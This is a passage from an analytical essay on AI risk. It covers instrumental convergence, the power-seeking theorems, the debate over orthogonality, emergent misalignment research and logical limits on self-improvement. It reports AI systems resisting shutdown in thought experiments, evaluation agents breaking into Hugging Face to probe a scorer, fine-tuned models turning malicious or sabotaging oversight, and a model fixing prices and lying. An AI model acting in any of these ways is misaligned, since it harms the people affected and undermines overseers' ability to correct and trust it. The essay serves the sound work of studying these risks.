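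We can infer little about what a machine would do from the orthogonality thesis. If almost any goal is possible, perhaps most goals are as harmless as counting sand. The argument for danger therefore depends on a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire more resources, unless its designers took special care. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and struggles to resist. Nobody says that adults have a drive to file tax returns, though most file one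 every year because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

An agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to survive, because it can usually do more to achieve that goal if it still exists. Bostrom argues that such an agent also has a reason to keep its present final goals, since a future version of itself with different goals would work towards something else. In his account, it can also have reason to improve its own thinking, develop better technology and acquire resources. The agent doesn't have to value any of these things for its own sake.

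LeCun and Zador ruled out a survival instinct in machines, and Russell replied to LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone has switched it off, so the coffee is more likely to arrive if the robot can disable anyone who might switch it off, and does. LeCun didn't dispute the logic. He answered that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, that designers could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour, and that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once the coffee had arrived.

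LeCun shifts the question from what goals machines have by nature to how well engineers can specify and correct those goals. That is a more useful question, and he may be right about it. But engineers can correct a machine after the fact only if it lets them, and a machine with a reason to keep its present goals has a reason to prevent the correction.

An AI might pursue some of the convergent means and not others. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so an AI might have little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as something continued to pursue its goals. Bales and colleagues report an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself, or building a better successor, if it couldn't be sure that the improved system would share its goals. It would face the same problem with its successor that people face with it. If Salib is right, the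 reasoning that makes a misaligned AI dangerous could also make it reluctant to start an intelligence explosion.

A system that seeks resources as a means to its goal would cause a catastrophe only if it gained enough of them to come into serious conflict with people. Bales and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. AI systems could be far more capable than people at tasks that bring power, such as persuasion or weapons design. They could be very numerous, since software is easy to copy. Or people could hand over control because the systems are useful, as an army might let AI run its drones. Torres compares the result to builders destroying an ant colony because it is where they plan to put houses.

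### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A small example shows how instrumental convergence can follow from counting. Suppose a system must choose between two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the system can choose B, C or D. We don't know how the system ranks the four outcomes, so we treat every ranking as equally likely.

There are 24 possible rankings. A comes first in 6 of them, and one of the outcomes behind the right door (B, C or D) comes first in the other 18. If every ranking is equally likely, a system that plans ahead will take the right door three times in four. It does so because its preferred outcome is more likely to be behind the door with more outcomes, not because it values having options for its own sake. If the right door kept 99 outcomes open, the system would choose it 99 times in 100. If A is being switched off,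 the system will therefore usually choose to avoid it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state and each state gives it some reward. Roughly speaking, they defined the power of a state as the reward that an agent starting there could expect if someone drew its goal at random and it then acted perfectly:

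Power(s) = average over goals R of V*(s, R)

V*(s, R) is the most reward that an agent with goal R can get from state s onwards. In the door example, suppose the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The left door then has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number. The right door has a power of 0.75, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

The theorems don't require every goal to be equally likely. For example, an agent goes left if its goal gives A a value of 10 and the other outcomes 3, 2 and 1. If those four values are shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way, the agent goes right under three-quarters of the resulting goals. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds whenever the options behind one choice include a matching copy of the options behind another, plus some more. Under most versions of any goal, an agent that cares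 enough about the long run then does better by making the choice that keeps more options open. Being switched off usually leads to one state in which nothing further happens, so under most versions such an agent does better by avoiding it.

Real systems don't act perfectly, but Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) that the counting argument doesn't require a perfect planner. It is enough that adjusting an agent's settings could redirect it towards any of the available outcomes. If there are many more ways to point it at outcomes behind the right door, most settings will send it there.

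The mathematics is sound, but it counts possible goals, and developers don't pick goals at random. Suppose they train a hundred systems to choose A, the option on the left, whenever someone asks, and the training works on 95 of them. Those 95 go left, even though three-quarters of possible goals lead right. We can't use that proportion to predict what these systems will do, because the training was meant to produce unusual goals.

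The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a different criticism in *Instrumental Divergence* (2023). He assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are random. He finds that a rational agent would then tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the tendencies he did find only weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

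In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad argues that the theorems fall far short of the conclusion people draw from them. In the theorems' sense, an agent seeks power by keeping more options open, and keeping three open instead of one is very different from disempowering humanity. A student who chooses a broad degree to keep more careers open is also seeking power in this sense.

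Turner himself came to doubt that a system's goals can be inferred from its training signal. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that reward changes a network's habits during training, and that the finished network need not be trying to get reward. If so, the boat that circled for points may have had only a habit that points had reinforced, not a goal of maximising them. The argument also weakens Dung's suggestion that the reward function determines a trained system's final goal.

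Trained systems are not necessarily safer than random ones. As Bales and colleagues note, some of Gallow's negative results also assume random desires, so they too could fail for the goals that training produces. Those goals might be safer than random ones if, as some people think, training on human writing makes alien goals unlikely. They might also be more dangerous. A company that trains AI agents on long commercial projects will reward the ones that keep their budget, avoid interruptions and work around obstacles, which are roughly the habits that the theorems predict for other reasons.

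AI systems also might not pursue goals as relentlessly as assumed so far. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes an agent that always does whatever maximises some fixed measure from a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards an outcome in many situations but doesn't take every opportunity to bring it about. A thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent, while one that bought up research laboratories to keep the room at the right temperature would be close to a maximiser. Grace imagines AI systems that use forecasts and strategic plans to try to make a supermarket chain profitable, but never consider manipulating everyone's brain, because it isn't the kind of thing they do.

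Grace adds that if maximisers tend to cause terrible side effects, customers have a reason to prefer something milder, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. This seems right, but it is less reassuring when the side effects fall on someone other than the customer, as she acknowledges, or when an AI's rivals are gaining ground by being less scrupulous.

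### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think there is a flaw in the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

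They accept both premises, but say that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the argument that AI will escape human control, it means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human abilities made much stronger. In the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

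Müller and Cannon then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, and someone who had grown up caring only about paperclips could come to see that this was a bad way to live. An intellect that exceeds ours in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, AlphaZero has plenty of it, but AlphaZero knows nothing beyond the games it plays, and it is hard to see how it would even begin to consider taking over the world. Müller and Cannon still accept that a purely instrumental system could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

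Häggström's reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would rarely change that goal. A paperclip maker would need a standard to judge whether protecting ecosystems was a better goal than making paperclips. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, so it should nearly always keep its current goal.

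Häggström allows exceptions in which a machine would give up its goal. Suppose a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to start caring about ecosystems instead. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will destroy every paperclip it finds. The paperclip maker would obey because doing so leads to more paperclips.

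Müller and Cannon also asked why a superintelligent Go player could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that killing all humans would be bad. Häggström answers that the machine could consider both. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing all humans would be bad is false, other things being equal, and an intelligent machine would see that. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "increases suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad and still go back to thinking about Go.

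This deals with the charge of arbitrariness, but Häggström concedes that his defence is partly circular. He assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else, and the two sides disagree partly about whether a superintelligence would have one. He also concedes that the defence fails if the moral realist's three conditions all hold. He doubts that they all do, but thinks nobody should put the probability at zero.

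The circularity matters more for trained networks than for an imaginary paperclip maker. Nobody writes a final goal into a language model, and the model may not contain a single standard for judging its other aims. Such a system might well revise its goals, as people do, but the new goals wouldn't necessarily be kinder. Bales and colleagues observe that many people in history had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe.

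AlphaZero is confined to board games because its training was narrow. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence already requires success across a wide range of environments, and a system that could run a company would have to understand suppliers, laws and the people who might close it down. Müller and Cannon suspect that such a system would also have to understand ethical reflection. They are probably right, but it could understand ethics without acting ethically, just as a successful fraudster understands trust and guilt very well and uses that understanding to choose victims.

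So the charge of equivocation doesn't defeat the argument, because a sufficiently broad instrumental intelligence could satisfy both premises. But Müller and Cannon do point out how much the argument assumes about the stability of goals. Häggström reports Stuart Armstrong's suggestion to think of an AI's goal as a point that moves over time and may eventually settle. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis describes the situation well, but in only one place if the moral realist is right. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, some good for people and some terrible, in which case developers would need to start the system close enough to a good one.

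### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. METR thought this explained their behavior better than an attempt to steal the answers.

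That explanation doesn't involve hatred of Hugging Face or a wish to rule anyone. Even if the agents had no motives at all, as Searle could argue, the company would still have had to deal with the break-in. The episode also resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, since knowing how a test is scored helps with almost any test.

It is weaker evidence about the goals of such systems in general. The evaluation tested hacking, so breaking into computers was close to the agents' assigned task, and they might have behaved differently if asked to book flights. Their final goals are also uncertain. They could have looked for the scorer to get a high score, to complete the task, or because training had given them a habit of probing whatever checks their work. Their written reasoning may not show which explanation is right, given that Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that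 it hadn't used.

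## Would a more human-like machine be safer?

A machine can be dangerous without human motives, but human motives might make it safer. Developers may already be giving machines some of these motives, because language models learn from human writing. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how text continues, using a large collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer as a helpful assistant would. If the model absorbs human values along with facts, the paperclip maker may be a poor guide to the machines people are building.

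### What human writing might pass on

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make this case in AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025). They say the classic argument for danger treats a machine's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. But a system that learns by imitating people should end up with roughly their goals, and they think language models show vaguely human goals in conversation. The models also don't seem to maximise anything. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine GPT-5 acting like the machine in one version of Bostrom's story, which is told to make exactly a million paperclips and turns the solar system into equipment for recounting them because it can never be quite certain of the total.

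They go too far in saying that this seems to refute the worry about instrumental convergence. Money and staying switched on are of little use to a chatbot that answers a question and stops, but both are useful to an agent that runs a business for a year, even if its goals are ordinary.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that the likeness will last. Developers now train many models further by rewarding long chains of reasoning that reach a correct answer, for instance in mathematics. This is closer to how AlphaZero learned chess than to imitation, so it could make a model's goals less like human ones.

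In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, argues from the example of human beings. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a few brilliant and well-read people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals to that extent, so he rejects the "practical" version of the orthogonality thesis. In his view, education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He cites the Second World War, in which he thinks the more moral side won partly because it attracted the better scientists.

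All of Aaronson's evidence comes from people, who usually have some capacity for sympathy before anyone educates them. A machine would need to get sympathy from somewhere else. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay written for a competition on AI risk, applies his idea to machines trained on human-generated content. It proposes testing whether an AI trained on the internet, where people love cats, would sacrifice countless cats for a negligible gain towards its goal if nobody had programmed it to spare them. Anyone who expects it to spare the cats must think that an AI learns values as well as facts from human data.

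The human writing used to train models also includes the idea of the paperclip maximiser. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that when someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. They think the model produced a goal that an AI might plausibly keep secret, based on what people have written about AI takeover.

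### Predicting people and resembling them

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that skill at imitating people doesn't require human motives. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict the behaviour of every drunk in a bar. She could become very good at this without drinking. A language model has to predict bankers, saints and bored teenagers, and it can't have all their motives at once. They conclude that predicting many individuals takes different machinery from being one of them.

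The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that a model can understand honesty without being honest. But he points to a difference between AI training and natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares often compare. Selection couldn't give our ancestors a direct desire to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, since it needs them to predict text. Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that later training will build the model's motives out of those concepts.

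Yudkowsky and Soares warn against both anthropomorphism and "mechanomorphism". In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they reject the argument that AIs will resent working without pay and take revenge, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuits that make people vengeful. They also reject the idea that a machine would blindly carry on with its task, like a runaway lawnmower, and never realise that people wanted something else. They expect a sufficiently capable AI to know what its operators meant, but fear that it wouldn't care.

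Marks and colleagues take the possibility of resentment more seriously. According to their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, so users interact with something like a character in a story. If the model has learned from human writing that someone in the Assistant's position would be bitter, it may play the Assistant as bitter, and a bitter character might sabotage its developer. This could happen whether or not the system feels anything. Yudkowsky and Soares object to assuming human emotions "without further argument", but the persona selection model offers an argument that a system might act as if it had them.

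It is less clear whether the character explains everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a neutral simulator with no aims of its own. At the other, it is more like an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could one day stop.

In one relevant experiment, they wrote a message in the user's voice promising one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, and tails meant one it tends to avoid. The model completed the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. It showed the same bias across 50 versions of the test, but before post-training, the model typically gave each outcome about half the probability.

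So post-training had given the model a preference that affected text outside the Assistant's lines. This fits badly with the view that the model is a simulator that only predicts how a coin lands, though Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter. If something besides the character has aims, a kind and honest Assistant is weaker evidence that the whole system is safe.

### Bad advice and broad malice

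Experiments on "emergent misalignment" show that a human-like character can also go wrong. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code and also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it.

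In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same pattern with bad advice. They generated questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on each set, they asked it 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong answers in every area produced broad misalignment, and correct ones didn't. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

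Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than blatantly wrong advice. Mixing in correct answers weakened the effect, but a dataset still produced mild misalignment when a quarter of its health answers were wrong, or three-quarters of its answers in the case of code.

Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. They gave higher scores to wrong answers, without showing the model any examples of bad answers, and it became misaligned too. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona". A score carries much less information than thousands of model answers, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on something the model had already learned.

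The result was milder in a more realistic test, in which the researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored zero on the 44 questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Why narrow training spreads

According to the persona selection model, someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious, or at least sarcastic, so training the Assistant to do this makes the language model portray it as that sort of person. The same reasoning covers cases that don't involve malice. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might have.

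Wang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in the models' internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest had already been responding to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

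*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

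The villains seem to come from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the relevant features in four openly available models, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. A likely reason is that the answers, unlike the stories, show the Assistant itself as a villain.

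*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) offers another explanation, that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment. It builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to maths problems makes a model more inclined to evil, even though the solutions don't obviously harm anyone. This explanation may be compatible with the persona account, since a character who keeps saying what it believes to be false is a liar. Neither explanation is complete. The persona account, for example, doesn't predict how coherent the bad character will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out.

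Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. Comparing percentages from different studies is therefore risky.

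The same doubts apply to attempts at repair. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment of their insecure-code model with 120 examples of secure code. But *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after harmless further training, the misalignment no longer appeared in general tests but persisted on prompts that resembled the original bad data.

Even so, several groups have now produced the effect in many different models, and the internal experiments are good evidence that characters the models had already learned are involved. A system that had never learned about human villains might have learned only to write insecure code.

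### Which human traits would help

Human-like characters can be dangerous without being villains. Salib and Goldstein observe that humans, though relatively well aligned, pose a catastrophic risk to humanity, partly because they compete for scarce resources. They expect people and capable AIs to compete similarly, and propose giving such AIs rights to hold property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that there is more to gain from cooperation than from violence. Competition can already bring out human vices in AI systems. Marks and colleagues report that when researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

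A human-like machine could also want to make people suffer, which an alien one wouldn't. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* points out that a paperclip maximiser, for example, has no interest in torture. It compares a random mind with a 99 per cent chance of causing extinction to a more human-like one with a 9 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 1 per cent chance of causing suffering. The numbers are invented, but the essay is right that someone who fears suffering more than extinction might hesitate to choose the human-like one.

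Human likeness helps most by making a machine easier to predict. If Marks and colleagues are right, dangerous behaviour will come from traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, and researchers can use the many examples in human writing to search a model for signs of them. Carlsmith agrees that alien motives make it harder to predict how a system will act in a new situation, but he doesn't think motives have to be human to be safe. An image classifier can sort pictures of cats reliably enough without seeing them as people do. He thinks an AI mainly needs a dependable disposition to refuse chances to go rogue, however that disposition works internally. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on this in a machine that was smarter than people and had alien motives.

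Shared values would also help, if developers could choose which ones machines share. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. But the machines would need good social motives, and he says nobody yet knows what code would produce them.

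Other human traits would make a machine harder to control. Most people don't want to die or to have someone else rewrite their values, and a machine that copied these preferences would resist correction to preserve itself as well as to protect its other goals. Marks and colleagues would like AI systems to be comfortable with being switched off or modified, which few characters in fiction are. They suggest writing stories about such AIs and adding the stories to the training data. A machine with both the best human values and this trait would refuse to lie to its operators because it cared about honesty, and would let them switch it off more readily than any person would.

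## Is there a logical limit to a program improving itself?

A machine's motives matter more if it can make itself more capable. Several people have argued that logic rules out such self-improvement or severely limits it. Most of their arguments rest on theorems, but the theorems often rule out less than people suppose.

### A program can read itself

A program needs access to its own code to rewrite it sensibly, and this can look impossible. If a program contained a complete copy of its own text, that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on, and no finite text could contain them all.

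The way out is to store a description once and use it twice. Here is an instruction in English that works this way:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it will write out exactly that line. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. This one is in the language Python:

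`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole program. The last command prints the template, replacing %r with a quoted copy of the template and the doubled percent sign with a single one. Zhang and colleagues point out that John von Neumann used the same trick in the 1940s to design a machine that could build a copy of itself from loose parts. The machine follows a blueprint to build its offspring, and also copies the blueprint without interpreting it, so that the offspring has one too.

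The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a much more general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. Take any computable procedure f that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. Then there is a program e for which

φ_e = φ_f(e)

Here φ_e means what program e does, so e behaves exactly as if someone had given its text to f and run the result. If f turns a text into a program that prints that text, then e prints its own text and is called a quine. f could also produce a program that looks for slow loops in the text, or one that simulates the text for a million steps and reports what happened. In each case, the theorem guarantees that some program does this to itself.

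Few programmers need the trick, because a program can usually open the file that contains its code. But a program can have its code without understanding it, and it still needs some way to identify which changes would help.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

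The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher. The designers also supply axioms, statements that the proofs can assume. These describe how the hardware carries out each instruction, what the initial program is, what the designers know about the environment, and what counts as success.

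A utility function u measures success. In a typical version, it is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Searching for proofs takes time that the machine could have spent earning rewards, so u includes the cost of the search.

The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program along with attempted proofs about them. It can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a valid rule of inference or recording something it has observed in its own memory. It looks for a proof of one kind of statement:

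u(run this rewrite now) > u(keep the present program running)

The machine changes its code only when it finds a proof that justifies a rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of keeping the present program, includes any better rewrite that the program might find later, because it would go on searching. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite that would make it 10 per cent faster but would tie it up for a week, and it would probably find one tomorrow that doubles its speed. It probably couldn't prove that starting the first rewrite is better than waiting. Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative, and he calls such rewrites globally optimal.

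This guarantee applies only to the rewrites that the machine makes, so a Gödel machine that never found a proof would satisfy the theorem and never improve. The guarantee also depends on the axioms and the utility function that the designers chose. If the axioms about the environment are consistent but false, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is a good idea.

The search would also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries small programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If one of these programs is 20 instructions long, with each instruction chosen from 10 options, and would find the needed proof in a second, the searcher could take around 10²⁰ seconds, or about three trillion years, to find that proof. In Schmidhuber's terms, this is still optimal up to a constant factor, because the 10²⁰ doesn't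 grow as the problems get harder. He adds that the machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would have to find the first such rewrite with the original searcher.

Some useful proofs may be short. The machine might easily prove, for example, that doubling the speed of part of its searcher is worth the moment it takes to make the change. But most changes that AI developers care about can't easily be proved worthwhile. Nobody can prove from axioms that a different mix of training data will make a language model better at law, so developers train the model and test it. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine likewise replace proof with testing.

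### Gödel, Rice and Löb

Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would miss some improvements. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Penrose used against AI, shows that some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms. If "this rewrite is useful" is one of them, the machine will never make the rewrite. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because he thinks humans couldn't do much then either. That seems hasty, since people often improve programs by trial and error without proving anything.

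Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns tests for good programs. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it plays chess well. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any program Q eventually stops. We would write a new program that first runs Q to the end and then plays chess as well as AlphaZero. The new program would be a strong player if Q stops, and would never make a move if Q runs for ever, so checking it would determine whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

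Zhang and colleagues conclude that no evaluator can correctly sort all possible changes to a program into improvements and failures. But a self-improving system doesn't need such an evaluator. It can accept only the changes it can verify, though it will miss some good ones. It can also measure something narrower, such as how well a program performs in its first million steps, by running the program. Human programmers have been improving software for decades without a universal test.

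Löb's theorem causes a different problem, one of trust. Suppose an AI system reasons from a set of axioms T and will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well. The successor will be cleverer, so the system can't predict each of its actions. It can rely only on the fact that the successor will also reason from T and will take an action only after proving that the action is good. To approve the successor, the system would need to prove that whatever T proves is true.

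In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed why a consistent formal system T can't prove that everything it proves is true. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then T already proves P. If T could prove this for every P, it could prove everything, including that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can prove this only for statements it can already prove. A program relying on T would have to check its successor's decisions one by one, which would leave little point in making the successor cleverer.

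The system could approve a successor with weaker axioms, since stronger axioms can sometimes establish that weaker ones are reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this as the problem of "tiling agents", which can approve successors of the same design, like identical tiles covering a floor. Paul Christiano and others proposed a partial workaround the same year, which Zhang and colleagues mention. In it, the system assigns probabilities to statements about its own reasoning.

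Löb's theorem makes it hard for a Gödel machine to replace its proof searcher, because a new searcher's value depends on whether what it proves will be true. But the theorem doesn't stop a system from trusting a successor based on evidence. People trust calculators and colleagues without proof that they are reliable, and a system could test its successor and accept some risk of being wrong. The risk is greatest where a mistake would alter the successor's goals, because a test might not reveal the change until much later. A system that cared a great deal about its goals might then decide not to build the successor, as Salib suggested.

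### Can a closed system create information?

Another argument is that a program can't improve without outside help because it can't create information. *Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 message to an internet mailing list, states that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Algorithmic complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's formula, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. If program A builds machine B without any input, then "run A" is nearly a full description of B, so B can't be much more complex than A.

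Strictly speaking, the claim is false. In *Re*, a reply in the same discussion, McCabe (2008) quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc, in which a machine copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in each new copy. The machine has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given level, so some descendants must be more complex than the original.

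A correct version has to count steps. To reproduce whatever a deterministic program p has produced after n steps, it is enough to specify p and n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, so

K(output after n steps) ≤ K(p) + log₂ n + smaller terms

This allows very little growth. A computer running a billion steps a second for 30 years completes about 10¹⁸ steps, and log₂ of 10¹⁸ is about 60. Thirty years of self-improvement in isolation would therefore add roughly 60 bits of complexity, about as many as a computer uses to store eight letters.

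Algorithmic complexity doesn't measure ability. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky notes that a machine could raise its complexity by adding random bits to itself, which wouldn't help it with mathematics. He also imagines a 400-bit program that, given unlimited memory and time, simulates a universe in which intelligent life evolves and builds a vast civilisation. By the mathematical definition, the whole civilisation has a complexity of only 400 bits. The programmer is far more complex than the civilisation, but probably worse at mathematics.

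In a more careful version of the argument, a program that could tell, for every program up to a certain size, whether it ever stops would need a complexity of at least about that size. A closed system can hardly increase its complexity, so there is a limit to how many of these problems it can solve. Yudkowsky accepts the limit but thinks real programs are far below it, which would leave them plenty of room to improve. He says he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 internal states solved this problem for every machine with up to 50 states.

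Chess shows how a program can become more capable while its algorithmic complexity hardly grows. The rules fit on a page and determine the best moves in every position. A short program that searched every continuation to the end would play perfectly, but it would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. Nobody can write down on a page how to play superbly with only five minutes to think. AlphaZero learned to do that from the rules and its own games, yet anyone could reproduce the trained system from the rules, the training program and the starting number for its random choices, so training added little to its algorithmic complexity.

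*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* objects that the complexity argument ignores running time, and that a program can improve by finding a faster program that provably does the same job. The argument therefore doesn't count AlphaZero's ability to find good moves quickly as a gain.

Computation can't supply facts that the starting information leaves open. A sealed computer could keep getting better at chess and mathematics, but it would need outside data to work out next year's copper price or whether a new drug damages the liver.

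### Language models trained on their own output

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026), the computer scientist Hector Zenil applied this kind of reasoning to language models that learn from text they have generated. He at first claimed to prove that such models inevitably degenerate as the share of fresh outside data falls towards zero. A revised version of the paper replaces that general claim with narrower results, which are easier to defend.

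The first of these concerns pure imitation. Suppose a model writes text with probabilities Q, and its successor learns probabilities R by trying to predict that text. The successor's average prediction error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

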